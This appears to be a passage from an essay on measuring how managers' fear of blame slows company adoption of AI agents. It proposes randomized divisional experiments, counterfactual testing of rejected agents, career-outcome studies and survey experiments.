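Adoption curves can't show how much of a delay comes from fear, however many years they cover. The best data would come from a company that reduced the blame for failure and changed nothing else. A bank with many divisions could promise a randomly chosen half of them that a failed agent would not count against anyone who had followed the approval procedure. Every division would have the same agents, prices and security tests. If the divisions with the promise approved agents sooner, or let them do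 more on their own, the reduced fear of blame would probably be the cause. The Stanford study could not isolate the effect of blame, because the companies that protected their reviewers from it also changed their bonuses.

Such an experiment would need nearly 400 decisions in each group to detect a rise in approvals from 40% to 50% by the usual statistical standards, more than most companies make in a year. Several banks could pool their decisions, or the researchers could measure waiting times, which carry more information than a yes or no. They would also need to record losses for a year or two afterwards. If the protected divisions approved twice as many agents and lost money on most of the additional ones, fear of blame had mostly been preventing losses.

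Companies could learn a lot by starting now to record when each reviewer received and answered a proposal, what changes the reviewer required, and what became of rejected agents. An insurer can run a rejected claims agent on last year's claims, without making any payments, to estimate what it gave up by rejecting the agent. This would not show how customers would have reacted, but companies now usually guess at what they lose by refusing.

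Researchers could use personnel records to measure the career risk by comparing the later pay and promotions of managers whose AI agents failed, managers whose agents succeeded, and managers who refused similar agents. Many surveys have covered whether executives think AI threatens their jobs, but few have tracked which of those executives later lost their jobs. Companies guard their personnel records, although government payrolls are often public.

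Adding a small experiment to existing surveys would cost little. About 117,000 American businesses answered the Census Bureau's recent questions on AI, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) drew on telephone interviews with 3,503 British businesses. Each survey could describe the same AI agent to every respondent but randomly vary whether independent tests had found it accurate and whether three competitors had bought it. If competitors' purchases still influenced hired managers who had seen good test results, but not owners who had seen the same results, the difference would roughly measure how much imitation comes from fear of blame.

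The timing of this research matters as much to a forecast as its design. The value of p depends on managers who have no competitor to follow, and each purchase leaves fewer of them. Researchers can still find such managers in most industries when they study agents that act without supervision, because these agents are still rare. It is probably too late to find them for chatbots.
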